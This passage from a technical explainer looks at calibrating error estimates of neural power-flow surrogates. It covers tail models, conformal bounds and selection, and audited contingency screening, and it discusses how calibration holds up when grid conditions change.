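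Wessel and colleagues then changed the training in several ways. In one, they gave errors above 12.5 metres per second extra weight in the CRPS. In another, they added a penalty for tail miscalibration, which they measured by combining the occurrence ratio with the spread of true values over the predicted tail. The table shows how performance on the test data changed at one strength of each adjustment, with improvements as positive numbers.

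| Model | Change to training | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | Accuracy (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Extra weight | +45% | −14% | −0.09% |
| Linear | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.77% |
| Neural network | Extra weight | +49% | +10% | −0.11% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.12% |
| Generative | Extra weight | +49% | +1% | −0.15% |
| Generative | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −0.98% |

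The extra weight roughly halved tail miscalibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The tail penalty helped less consistently and had worse side effects. It increased the linear model's overall miscalibration by 187%, but from a small starting value, and in absolute terms the tail improved by more than the overall calibration worsened. For the neural network, the penalty's average gain was small, partly because it helped the worst networks but slightly harmed some that were already good.

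Penalizing the neural networks for overall miscalibration improved their overall calibration by 41% but made their tail calibration 59% worse. Improving the usual calibration measure can therefore make the predicted probabilities of extreme events less reliable.

The extra weight in this study applies to a range of wind speeds, and the true distribution is still the best possible forecast. Giving extreme cases more weight in the training data, by contrast, makes a model overestimate the probability of extreme events, as *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026) explains. The paper uses a separate calibration set to correct the overestimate.

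### Replacing the Gaussian after training

The grid network of Donnot and colleagues outputs only one number per line, so it predicts no tail that training could improve. The error model can still be changed after training.

The simplest replacement is the observed distribution of the residuals, which quantile recalibration also gives for a fixed Gaussian. The exceedance probability is then the share of calibration residuals larger than cᵢ − ŷᵢ, the distance from the prediction to the limit. This accounts for both skew and heavy tails without assuming a shape. (Conformal methods also start from ranked residuals, but use them to set bounds.)

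Estimating small probabilities directly from the residuals takes a lot of data. With m independent residuals, the relative standard error of a small probability p is about 1/√(mp), so estimating a probability of 0.3% to within 10% takes about 33,000 residuals. With 75 residuals, the smallest probability above zero is 1.3%, and every case beyond the largest residual gets a probability of zero. Allen and colleagues point out the same problem with a weather forecast that consists of 51 simulations.

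Dividing each residual by its line's σ and pooling all 186 lines would provide more data, but it would assume that every line's errors have the same shape. Errors within a grid state are also probably correlated.

A Student-t error model needs only one more parameter than the Gaussian:

P(yᵢ > cᵢ) = 1 − T((cᵢ − ŷᵢ)/sᵢ)

T is the cumulative distribution function of the t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, and sᵢ is a scale that replaces σᵢ. Both ν and sᵢ can be estimated by maximum likelihood. A single huge residual affects this fit less than it affects the mean squared residual, so the relative scales of the lines may also be more reliable.

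With 75 independent residuals and a true ν (the number of degrees of freedom) of 3, the standard error of the estimated ν is about 1.2. Even an estimate of 5 would be much better than assuming a Gaussian, because it gives a 0.18% probability of exceeding a margin of 4 standard deviations, where the true value is 0.31% and the Gaussian gives 0.003%. Sharing one ν among all the lines would make the estimate more precise. The Student-t fit was very good on eight of Pernot's nine datasets. But the distribution is symmetric, so it can't represent skew, and it would fit poorly if almost all errors were small and a few were enormous.

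A separate tail model uses only the largest residuals. Extreme value theory suggests the generalised Pareto distribution, which Allen and colleagues discuss as a model for values above a high threshold. For residuals above a threshold u, it gives

P(r > x) = P(r > u) × [1 + ξ(x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ)

The scale β and the shape ξ are estimated from the residuals above u. If 5% of residuals lie above u, only about four of 75 residuals are available for the fit. With 1,000 independent residuals, there would be 50. For Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, ξ is 1/3, and its standard error with those 50 residuals would still be about 0.19. The model can give probabilities beyond the largest residual only by assuming that the tail keeps the same form there.

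Another approach is to keep the Gaussian and correct its exceedance probabilities. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, fit a smooth curve with three parameters from the stated probability p to a corrected probability q:

ln[q/(1 − q)] = a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c

Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The curve uses all the calibration cases, including those below the limit. A second correction adjusts the predicted distribution above the limit, but can use only the cases that exceeded the limit. With 20 exceedances divided into ten groups, each group has about two. On eight benchmark datasets, the combined method improved calibration at the chosen threshold but made accuracy and overall calibration somewhat worse.

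Wessel and Allen instead divide the possible outcomes into ranges, apply quantile recalibration within each range, and rescale each range's probability to match its observed frequency. Their method substantially improved forecasts of negative electricity prices with negligible loss of accuracy. It requires enough observations in every range, including the range above the limit, where observations are rare.

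A grid operator who needs only the probability of an overload could use Shahroudi and Kull's three-parameter curve without the correction to the values above the limit. Fitting the curve still requires observed overloads, so a line that never exceeded its limit in the calibration set would have to share a curve with other lines. A Student-t model can use that line's residuals even though they all come from safe cases, which makes it more practical when there are only 75 grid states.

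## Can safety bounds be set without assuming Gaussian errors?

An operator who doesn't trust the assumed error distribution can use an upper bound that the true flow will rarely exceed, which is simpler than a probability. Conformal prediction sets such bounds by ranking past errors, and its guarantee holds whatever distribution the errors follow.

### Split conformal prediction

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the simplest version, split conformal prediction. It is usually used to give an interval around the prediction, but a line limit needs only an upper bound:

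1. Train the network and freeze it.
2. Calculate the residual, yⱼ − ŷⱼ, for each of m calibration cases.
3. Sort the residuals from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a miss rate α and take the k-th smallest residual, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, written ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Call this residual q.
5. For a new case, add q to the prediction. The upper bound is ŷ + q.

Suppose that nine calibration residuals for one line, in amperes, are −6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9. For α = 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth-smallest residual, 4 A. If the network predicts 95 A, the bound is 99 A, which is within the line's limit of 100 A. For α = 10%, k is 9 and q is 9 A, so the bound is 104 A, which exceeds the limit.

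The guarantee is

P(y ≤ ŷ + q) ≥ 1 − α

The coverage guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new case is like the calibration cases, its residual is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is at most the k-th smallest calibration residual is therefore k/(m + 1), or 8/10 in the first example. If no two residuals are equal, the coverage is also less than 1 − α + 1/(m + 1), as Georgiou, Paphitis and colleagues note in *A Mean Variance Estimation Model for Predicting Total Load Shedding*, so the bound is not needlessly high.

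"Like the calibration cases" means exchangeable with them. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, define cases as exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The network doesn't have to be accurate, since an inaccurate network gets a large q.

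The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. Coverage varies from one calibration set to another, following a beta distribution, according to *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025). With 75 residuals and α = 5%, coverage averages 96%, but about 27% of calibration sets would give a bound with less than 95% coverage.

The guarantee also holds only on average over easy and hard cases. Bounds can be made wider where the network predicts larger errors by dividing each residual by a σ that depends on the input, ranking the results and multiplying back. Georgiou and colleagues did this when predicting the share of demand lost in cascading failures on a 39-node grid. Their 95% intervals averaged 0.19 in width, compared with 0.31 for constant-width intervals around equally accurate predictions, and both had about 95% coverage. They trained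 σ with a Gaussian likelihood even though lost demand can't be negative, and the conformal step corrected for the wrong shape. Dividing by a fixed σ for each line would leave that line's bound unchanged.

### The price of a small miss rate

The method needs a k-th smallest residual, so k can't exceed m. In the example, α = 5% would require the tenth smallest of nine residuals. The bound is then infinite, which is valid but useless. A finite bound requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases:

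| Miss rate α | Calibration cases needed | Gaussian bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | ŷ + 1.64σ |
| 1% | 99 | ŷ + 2.33σ |
| 0.1% | 999 | ŷ + 3.09σ |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | ŷ + 3.72σ |

A Gaussian model can give all four bounds from 75 residuals, because it extrapolates, although heavy-tailed errors would exceed the strictest ones too often.

Even 999 cases are barely enough to set a 0.1% bound. The bound is then the largest residual in the set, which varies a lot from one sample to another. There is a 13% chance that the bound's actual miss rate is above 0.2%.

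One simulation gives the flow on every line, so the same 999 cases can be used to set bounds for the whole grid. But the cases can't all come from a few grid states, because contingencies from those states are not exchangeable with one from a new state. A cautious user of the 2018 ranking study's calibration set would draw one random contingency from each of its 75 states, and the smallest miss rate they could choose would then be 1/76, or 1.3%.

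Pasche and colleagues reach smaller miss rates by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest calibration scores. Because the fitted quantile may be too low, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for it. For a miss rate of α = 0.1%, one choice is a 99.95% confidence interval for the 99.95% quantile. This gives a finite bound, but its coverage is guaranteed only if the confidence interval is valid, which again depends on an assumption about the tail.

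### One line or the whole grid

Setting a bound for each transmission line separately does little to ensure that all the lines stay within their bounds at once. In *Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies*, Balaraman, Srinivasan and Sundar (2026) set margins for errors in forecasts of demand and renewable generation on a grid with 120 branches, using 120 calibration cases and 132 test cases. With a nominal coverage of 90% for each line, the flows stayed within their margins 86% of the time on average, but all the flows did so at once in only 5.3% of the test cases.

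Balaraman and colleagues also built a joint version. It divides each line's deviation by a typical size estimated from separate data, keeps only the largest result in each case, and ranks those. With this version, all the flows stayed within their margins in 87% of the test cases, but the margins were much wider, which could leave no feasible way to run the grid. They therefore used the separate margins for adjusting generation. A flow can leave its margin and still be below its limit, and only one of the 132 test cases had an overload.

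For contingencies, the joint version would clear a case if its smallest standardised margin is above the ranked cutoff. This ranks cases in the same order as the maximum rule of Donnot and colleagues. At most a share α of all contingencies would then be both dangerous and cleared. On the 2018 test grid, only 4.2% of double losses were dangerous, so clearing all double losses would satisfy the guarantee for α = 5%.

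### The GridFM study

In *Trustworthiness Layer for Foundation Models in Power Systems*, Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis (2026) added conformal bounds to GridFM, an open-source foundation model for power grids. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. They adapted GridFM to predict voltages after a contingency and calculated the line currents from the predicted voltages.

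The calibration set had about 20,000 cases, each with one to five components lost. Each line got a separate bound for each number of lost components, which avoids pooling single losses with more severe ones. A line was flagged if its upper bound exceeded its limit. The next table gives the results for a nominal coverage of 90%, on test cases spread evenly from N-1 to N-5. Precision is the share of flagged lines that were overloaded.

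| Grid and training cases | Overloads caught, prediction only | Overloads caught, with bound | Precision, prediction only | Precision, with bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 nodes, N-1 | 0.486 | 0.915 | 0.174 | 0.206 |
| 118 nodes, N-1 and N-2 | 0.736 | 0.931 | 0.537 | 0.325 |
| 118 nodes, N-1 to N-5 | 0.726 | 0.901 | 0.360 | 0.283 |
| 24 nodes, N-1 | 0.199 | 0.521 | 0.071 | 0.131 |
| 24 nodes, N-1 and N-2 | 0.488 | 0.903 | 0.473 | 0.416 |
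| 24 nodes, N-1 to N-5 | 0.902 | 0.966 | 0.736 | 0.633 |

For every 1,000 real overloads in the second row, the predictions alone catch 736 and raise about 630 false alarms. The bounds catch 931 and raise about 1,930, which is between six and seven more false alarms for each additional overload caught. The bounds still compare well with the DC approximation, which catches 801 and raises about 7,050 false alarms.

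The fourth row shows that, at a nominal 90%, the model trained only on single losses caught 52% of the overloads on the 24-node grid. It caught 94% after single losses, but 73% after double losses and 43% after five losses. Bounds with exactly 90% coverage at every level could still have produced these figures, because 90% coverage doesn't mean catching 90% of overloads. Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis imply that it does when they describe calibration as raising the share caught "toward the target".

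### Coverage and the share of overloads caught

The method misses an overload when the bound is at or below the limit but the true value is above it:

ŷ + q ≤ c < y

An overload is missed when the true value exceeds the line's limit but the bound does not. The true value is then above the bound, so the bound has failed. Since the bound fails in at most a share α of all cases, missed overloads can make up at most that share. If overloads make up a share π of all cases, the share caught is at least 1 − α/π. With α = 10% and π = 4%, this is negative, so 90% coverage does not guarantee that any overloads are caught. To guarantee catching 90% of them, α must be 0.4%. For a line that is overloaded in one case in 1,000, the same guarantee requires α = 0.01%, and thus 9,999 calibration cases.

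In practice the failures are concentrated among the overloads, because the network is more likely to have predicted too low when the true value is high. Here are two imaginary networks for a line with a limit of 100 A. Predictions average 80 A, and the errors are Gaussian and independent of the predictions. The true flows have the same distribution in both columns, with 3.7% of cases overloaded.

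| | Accurate network | Poor network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the predictions | 10 A | 5 A |
| Typical error σ | 5 A | 10 A |
| Bound with 90% coverage | ŷ + 6.4 A | ŷ + 12.8 A |
| Average residual among overloads | 4.9 A | 19.6 A |
| Coverage among overloads | 63% | 10% |
| Overloads caught, prediction only | 45% | under 0.1% |
| Overloads caught, with bound | 87% | 31% |

The average residual over all cases is zero for both networks, and both bounds have exactly the nominal coverage. The share of overloads caught is higher than the coverage among overloads because a bound of 103 A still raises the alarm even though it is below the true flow of 108 A. The poor network resembles the fourth row of the GridFM table in that its predictions barely distinguish overloads from other cases, and a bound of constant width can't add that information.

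The opposite selection has the same problem. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, used a network to look for active drugs in a set of molecules, only 3% of which were active. They selected each molecule whose prediction set contained "active" and nothing else. At 90% coverage, about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive, and at 99% coverage, more than 35% still were.

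### Controlling errors among the selected cases

Jin and Candès therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong choices among the selected cases. In drug discovery, a wrong choice wastes an experiment. They point out that reversing the sign of the outcome controls the share of high-risk cases among those filtered out, which is what matters when an operator clears contingencies without simulating them. Their procedure, conformal selection, would work like this on a grid:

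1. Give every contingency a danger score, such as its largest exceedance probability.
2. For each new contingency, count the dangerous calibration cases with the same or a lower score. Add 1 and divide by m + 1. The result is its conformal p-value.
3. Sort the p-values of the N new contingencies from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate β and find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most βk/N. Clear those k contingencies.

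Suppose there are 999 calibration cases and 1,000 new contingencies, and β is 0.5%. If only three dangerous calibration cases score as low as the new contingency with the 900th-lowest score, that contingency's p-value is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. The threshold for k = 900 is 0.45%, so the operator can clear at least 900 contingencies. On average, at most 0.5% of the cleared contingencies are dangerous. A β of 5% would be meaningless if only 4% of all contingencies were dangerous.

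The guarantee requires exchangeable data but not a good score. A bad score only reduces the number of cases cleared. Jin and Candès show that, with plenty of data, the best score ranks cases by their true exceedance probability. The Gaussian exceedance probability is therefore a natural choice, and it can be far from calibrated as long as it ranks the cases roughly correctly.

A false discovery rate is an average over repeated use, and the share of errors in any one list may be higher. Song and colleagues instead bound the share in the actual list, with a chosen confidence, at every cutoff at once, so an operator could look at the results before deciding how many contingencies to clear. In 100 simulated trials with a target confidence of 90%, the bound held at every cutoff in 96. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) compares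 the two kinds of guarantee for selecting low-risk patients and finds that controlling the average typically selects more of them.

Operators often start with the number of simulator runs they can make rather than an error rate. *Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control* (Gao, 2026) takes a target number of selections and reports a corresponding error rate. Simply raising the rate until the list is long enough can invalidate the guarantee, because the same data are used both to choose the rate and to test the selections. Gao instead mixes the p-values with artificial ones and chooses the rate before revealing which are which. In a search for about 50 genes linked to a type of breast cancer, the method selected 64 at a reported rate of 24%. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) also allows the rate to be chosen after seeing the data, but in Gao's comparison its method selected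 no genes even at a rate of 50%. Gao's method meets the target only approximately, so an operator with a hard limit of 50 runs could not check all 64 selections.

All of these methods count an overload of 1% and one of 50% as the same error. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) allows any loss L between 0 and 1, such as the rescaled size of the overload. Its method uses the calibration data to calculate a nonnegative number E for each case, such that the average of L × E is at most 1. It clears a case when E is at least 1/α. In every cleared case αE is at least 1, so L is at most αLE. The loss from cleared cases, averaged over all cases, is therefore at most α.

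This average includes all cases, cleared or not. If an operator clears only two of 1,000 contingencies and one is dangerous, the average loss is just 0.1%, even though half of the cleared cases are dangerous. Bai and Jin therefore offer a second procedure that controls the average loss per cleared case. Manoharan also limits the rate of violations among skipped contingencies, using a fresh random sample of simulations.

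None of this controls the share of overloads caught. Conformal risk control can, if missed hazards are counted as the loss. *CRC-Screen* (2026) uses it to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A grid operator would sort only the dangerous calibration cases by danger score and set the cutoff low enough to catch the target share. With 99 dangerous cases and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest score. A new dangerous case is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, and it falls below the cutoff and is missed in only ten of them. The minimum sample size now counts only dangerous cases, with at least nine needed for a target of 90% and 99 for a target of 99%.

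Some similar-sounding guarantees are much weaker. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) sets the length of a checklist by the acceptable probability of missing all the severe contingencies, so a list that included only one of ten severe contingencies would count as a success.

### Ranking with bounds and with probabilities

A bound answers yes or no at one chosen level, which is awkward for someone who has to decide what to check first. Sorting by how far the bounds lie above the limit doesn't solve this. Suppose that two lines have Gaussian errors and limits of 100 A:

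| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 99 A | 90 A |
| Typical error σ | 2 A | 10 A |
| Exceedance probability | 31% | 16% |
| 80% upper bound | 100.7 A | 98.4 A |
| 95% upper bound | 102.3 A | 106.4 A |

Line A is more likely to be overloaded. The 80% bounds put it first, but the 95% bounds put line B first.

The conformal p-value is a better score for ranking. For a single line, Jin and Candès interpret it as the smallest α at which the bound clears the limit, which is 20% in the example with nine residuals. But with 75 residuals it can take only 76 values, and every case whose distance to the limit exceeds the largest residual gets the same value, 1.3%. Most contingencies are far from any limit, so most would tie.

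The Gaussian probabilities separate those cases and estimate the residual risk, while a conformal guarantee gives only an upper bound on it. With α = 1% and 17,391 contingencies per grid state, that bound allows an average of up to 174 dangerous contingencies per state among those cleared.

The two approaches work well together. The Gaussian model ranks the contingencies, and conformal calibration determines how many of them the operator has to simulate, which may be more than the budget allows. On the 2018 test grid, catching 90% of the dangerous double losses would take at least 650 simulations per state even with a perfect ranking, compared with a budget of 186.

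## Does the calibration survive a change in conditions?

The Gaussian error model and the conformal bound both assume that today's errors resemble those in the calibration set. A heat wave or a new wind farm can break that assumption. The network may become biased, predicting too low on some lines, and its errors may become more scattered.

Suppose a line has a standardised margin of 3, based on a σ measured last month. The table gives the actual margin and exceedance probability after different changes, assuming the errors are still Gaussian.

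| Change since calibration | Actual margin | Actual exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.13% |
| Predictions are too low by one old σ | 2 | 2.3% |
| σ doubles | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| Both | 1 | 15.9% |

When σ doubles, the true risk is about 50 times the stated 0.13%. Conformal bounds fail in the same way. If the spread of Gaussian errors doubles, an upper bound calibrated for 99% coverage covers only 88% of the true values.

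Neither method can detect the change on its own, because both rely on a stored number, σ̂ or the conformal margin q, and new inputs come without true values to compare with the predictions. Operators can measure the flows on the grid as it is, but only the simulator can compute the flows that would follow a line loss.

### How much the errors can change

*Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* reports tests of a network trained on an intact 30-node grid. The network received only demand and generator settings, so its inputs did not show that a line was out. After the grid lost its most heavily loaded line, the network's average error was 23 to 98 times as large as before, depending on how the outputs were scaled. A network that did receive the new grid layout had errors 5 to 12 times as large as before.

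Most of the first network's error was bias. Replacing the stored average of each output with the average from 400 fresh simulations removed about 89% of it. Donnot and colleagues' network receives the list of lost lines, but it could have the same problem with changes that its inputs leave out, such as a rebuilt line.

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023), Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön calibrated 90% intervals on held-out images and tested them on other images. In a cell-counting task, all five basic methods had almost exactly 90% coverage when the test images resembled the training images. When the training images contained 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200, the coverage of a Gaussian ensemble fell to about 59%. Gaussian errors with mean zero would produce the same drop if their σ doubled and the intervals stayed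 the same width.

On tissue images from different institutions, most methods covered only 55–70% of the true values. Coverage fell less, to 82–89%, on satellite images of countries absent from the training data. All five methods became overconfident, including conformal prediction.

A network that outputs its own σ may increase it in unfamiliar conditions, but not necessarily by enough. In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate blood pressure from an optical pulse sensor and tested them on four outside datasets. On one of these, the average stated uncertainty for systolic pressure was 15% higher than on familiar data (12.6 mmHg, up from 10.9), while the average error was 51% higher (19.3 mmHg, up from 12.8).

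Recalibration on familiar data still helped on that outside dataset. It improved an ensemble's interval score from 99.6 to 89.1, where lower is better because the score penalizes both wide intervals and missed values. The same recalibrated ensemble scored 62.2 on familiar data, though part of that gap comes from less accurate predictions rather than poor calibration. Moulaeifard and colleagues suggest that the correction carries over only if the relationship between stated uncertainty and actual error stays the same.

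That condition can fail, as it did for Hekler and colleagues' image classifiers under severe shift. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image classifiers, a scale factor fitted to clean images barely changed the calibration error under heavy cloud, which was 0.403 with the factor and 0.400 without it.

### Unfamiliar materials and active learning

Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, trained networks to predict the formation energy of materials, leaving out every material that contained a chosen element. With fluorine left out, the average error was 0.036 electronvolts per atom on familiar materials and 1.09 on materials with fluorine, about 30 times as large. With iron left out, the error rose only from 0.037 to 0.064. The error on familiar materials was nearly the same in both tests, so it could not be used to predict which change would be harmful.

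The researchers then calibrated the stated uncertainties using residuals from familiar materials, adjusting σ with either a straight-line formula or a small neural network. In the fluorine test, the neural network removed nearly all the miscalibration on familiar materials, but the straight-line formula carried over slightly better to materials with fluorine. Across all the tasks, better calibration on familiar data sometimes came with worse calibration on unfamiliar data, and sometimes the reverse.

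The study's main concern was active learning, which uses a model's uncertainty estimates to choose cases to add to its training data. Dale and colleagues repeatedly added the unfamiliar materials with the largest σ. When fluorine was the missing element, choosing materials at random worked about as well or better for formation energy until roughly 20% of the available materials were in the training set. For another property, the band gap, no uncertainty method beat random choice.

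This is weaker evidence about calibration than the paper's title suggests. The uncertainties failed at least partly because they ranked the materials badly, and a straight-line correction with a positive slope can't change which materials have the largest σ. The result gives a grid operator a reason not to rely on the largest stated σ when choosing new cases to simulate.

More varied training reduces the errors but may not remove the problem. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026), Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues trained three networks on grids of 30, 57 and 118 nodes and tested them on an unseen 500-node grid. Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines during training improved one network's results by up to 54.6%. Removing extra lines and generators at random didn't consistently help, and training on all three small grids together did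 not match training on the large one. *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (2026) describes failures outside the training conditions as silent and notes that checking the predictions requires extra simulator runs.

### Screening a grid under heavier load

Manoharan studied how a change in conditions affects the screening of single-line losses. The surrogate is a linear approximation, not a neural network. It starts from the simulated flows on the intact grid, uses fixed factors to estimate how the lost line's power spreads over the other lines, and scores each contingency by the worst estimated overload.

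The hardest test used PEGASE, a 1,354-node grid with about 1,750 single-line losses to screen in each grid state. The permitted violation rate was 15%, so up to 15% of the skipped contingencies could overload a line.

| Screening rule | Violations among skipped cases | Contingencies simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Skip every case that the surrogate predicts to be safe | 34% | 1% |
| The same, with a 10% safety margin | 34% | 1% |
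| Skip cases below a threshold calibrated on past data | 67% | under 0.5% |
| Simulate the highest-scoring cases, up to a fixed number | 6.8% | 47% |
| Audited method | 1.1% | 47% |

The safety margin made no difference because the surrogate's errors were too large. In the most stressed conditions, the surrogate predicted no overload for 97% of the contingencies, although all of them caused one.

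The table doesn't show that calibrating on past data was worse than not calibrating. The first three rules skipped at least 98% of the contingencies, so the violation rate among the skipped contingencies must be close to the rate among all of them. A single set of contingencies can't have overall violation rates of both 34% and 67%. The numbers would be consistent if the calibrated threshold was tested only on the more stressed half of the data, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

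The audited method also ran at least 30 times as many simulations as the first three rules. A fairer comparison is with the fourth rule, which ran the same number of simulations and had 6.8% violations. The audited method may have done better by running more simulations in stressed grid states and fewer in calm ones.

The paper attributes the shift in this test to a new controller in one place and to scaled demand in another. A separate test on a 300-node grid did change the controller, from a simple dispatch rule to one that minimised cost and ignored line losses. The share of contingencies causing overloads rose from 30% to 61%. With a threshold calibrated under the old rule, 16.6% of the skipped cases were violations, slightly above the permitted 15%. The audited method lowered this to 4.3% but had to simulate 84% of the contingencies, compared with 54% for the old threshold.

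### How the audit works

The audit replaces past calibration data with a sample of current cases. For each grid state, it has five steps:

1. Score every contingency with the surrogate.
2. Draw a random sample of the contingencies, without regard to which ones are dangerous, and simulate them.
3. Set a low score threshold. Among the sampled cases below it, count the violations and calculate an upper confidence limit on the violation rate.
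4. If that limit is at most the permitted rate α, raise the threshold and repeat step 3. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.
5. Simulate every case above that threshold and skip the unsampled cases below it.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the violation rate among all cases below the final threshold is at most α. These cases include the sampled ones, which the operator has already simulated. If the sampled cases make up a share f of those below the threshold, the guaranteed limit on the violation rate among the skipped cases is α/(1 − f), or 18.75% when α is 15% and f is 20%.

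Poor scores require extra simulations but don't invalidate the guarantee, as in conformal selection, so a neural network's exceedance probabilities could serve as the scores. Correlated errors within a grid state greatly reduced the evidence in the 2018 calibration set, but they don't matter here because the audit draws conclusions only about the current state.

The smallest useful sample follows from the best possible outcome, in which the sample contains no violations. If the true violation rate were α, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases would be (1 − α)ⁿ. To rule out a rate that high with confidence 1 − δ, this probability must be at most δ:

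(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

n ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

The inequality reverses in the last line because ln(1 − α) is negative. For α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, the result is 14.2, so the audit needs at least 15 sampled cases below the threshold. If one of them is a violation, the audit needs at least 25 cases.

In the experiments, Manoharan looked at the audit results for eight sample sizes and then chose the smallest that passed. To allow for that choice, each size has to pass with δ/8 instead of δ, which raises the minimum sample size.

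| Permitted violation rate α | Minimum sample, one fixed size | Minimum sample, best of eight sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 27 |
| 5% | 45 | 86 |
| 1% | 230 | 437 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,380 |

Manoharan checked the guarantee on thousands of batches of about 1,000 contingencies, with α = 15% and δ = 10%. The violation rate exceeded 15% in 5.8% of the batches on a 118-node grid and in no batches on the two larger grids.

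### The cost in simulations

The next table gives the share of contingencies that the audited method simulated for a single grid state.

| Grid | Contingencies | α = 15% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 nodes | 173 | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 nodes | about 268 | 25% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,354 nodes (PEGASE) | about 1,750 | 47% | 53% | 76% |

At 100%, the method saves nothing, because the grid state has too few contingencies to certify such a low rate.

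Two tables give the share of PEGASE contingencies simulated at α = 15% as 47%, and another gives it as 23%. The 23% figure is inconsistent with the violation rates listed beside it, which are 34% among all contingencies and 0.3% among the skipped ones. Out of 1,000 contingencies, 340 would be violations, and 230 simulations could find at most 230 of them. At least 110 violations would then be among the 770 skipped contingencies, a rate of at least 14%.

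Reaching 0.3% requires simulating at least 34% of the contingencies, so 47% is possible. Simulating 47% would also save 53%, which is within the paper's overall claim of 29% to 75%, whereas simulating 23% would save 77%.

A permitted rate of 15% would be useless on the 2018 test grid, because an operator could skip everything without exceeding it. Even if the operator used all 186 simulator runs for the audit and found no violations, the lowest rate they could certify with 90% confidence would be 1.2%, which would still allow about 210 dangerous contingencies per grid state.

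### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Recalibrate on fresh cases | Upcoming cases will resemble the fresh ones |
| Calibrate by group | The mixture of groups may change, but the errors within each group do not |
| Widen σ | The errors have not grown by more than the chosen factor |
| Keep checking random cases | The checks are a random sample of current cases, and the simulator is right |

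Recalibration can start with few cases. For a surrogate for simulations of fusion plasmas, *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026) gives nine cases as the minimum for a conformal interval with 90% coverage on a new device. Few cases are also enough to detect a large change. If errors are Gaussian with mean zero, a test on ten independent residuals would detect a doubling of σ about 92% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

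Correcting the predictions themselves can take many more simulations. The whitening method used 400 solved cases for each line outage on the 118-node grid. Simulating an outage directly takes one run for each pattern of demand and generation, so the correction saves simulations only if the operator evaluates the same outage under more than 400 patterns.

Calibrating by group, as the GridFM study did, protects against a change in the mix of cases. If double losses become more common but no harder to predict, a σ fitted only to double losses stays correct, while a σ pooled across all cases does not. Grouping doesn't help if a heat wave changes the errors within every group.

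A related method reweights the calibration cases to match the current mixture of inputs. It assumes that similar inputs still produce similar errors and that the calibration set contains cases like the current ones. If the set contains no such cases, the conformal interval becomes infinite, which the fusion paper calls the correct answer.

Widening σ requires no new simulations, but someone has to choose the factor. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives coverage guarantees for classifiers by assuming a limit on how far the inputs shift. It also analyses the effect of raising the conformal threshold by a fixed amount. In the paper's experiments, the proposed method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger sets of possible answers.

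On a grid, scaling up the error estimates by a large enough factor would make the stated probabilities useless for deciding which simulations to skip. If errors could grow 20-fold, as they did after some line losses, a case with a margin of 3 standard deviations would get an exceedance probability of 44%, and almost every case would need a simulation.

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs can help decide when to recalibrate. The fusion paper sets the alarm at the 99th percentile of a score on familiar data, so about 1% of familiar cases trigger it, and flagged cases go to the simulator. But an alarm can't detect a change the inputs don't show, such as an unrecorded line outage. Gustafsson and colleagues also found that intervals were often overconfident even after similar alarms had removed the most unfamiliar images.

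Random checks require the weakest assumptions, but they also require simulations in every grid state and do not improve the predictions. The operator can also use their residuals to update σ. Checking 20% of the single losses on the 186-line grid would give about 37 residuals per line, enough to estimate the current σ for single losses to within about 12% if the errors are Gaussian. The operator should use the new σ only from the next grid state onwards, because rescoring the current contingencies with it would make the scores depend on the audit results and invalidate the guarantee.
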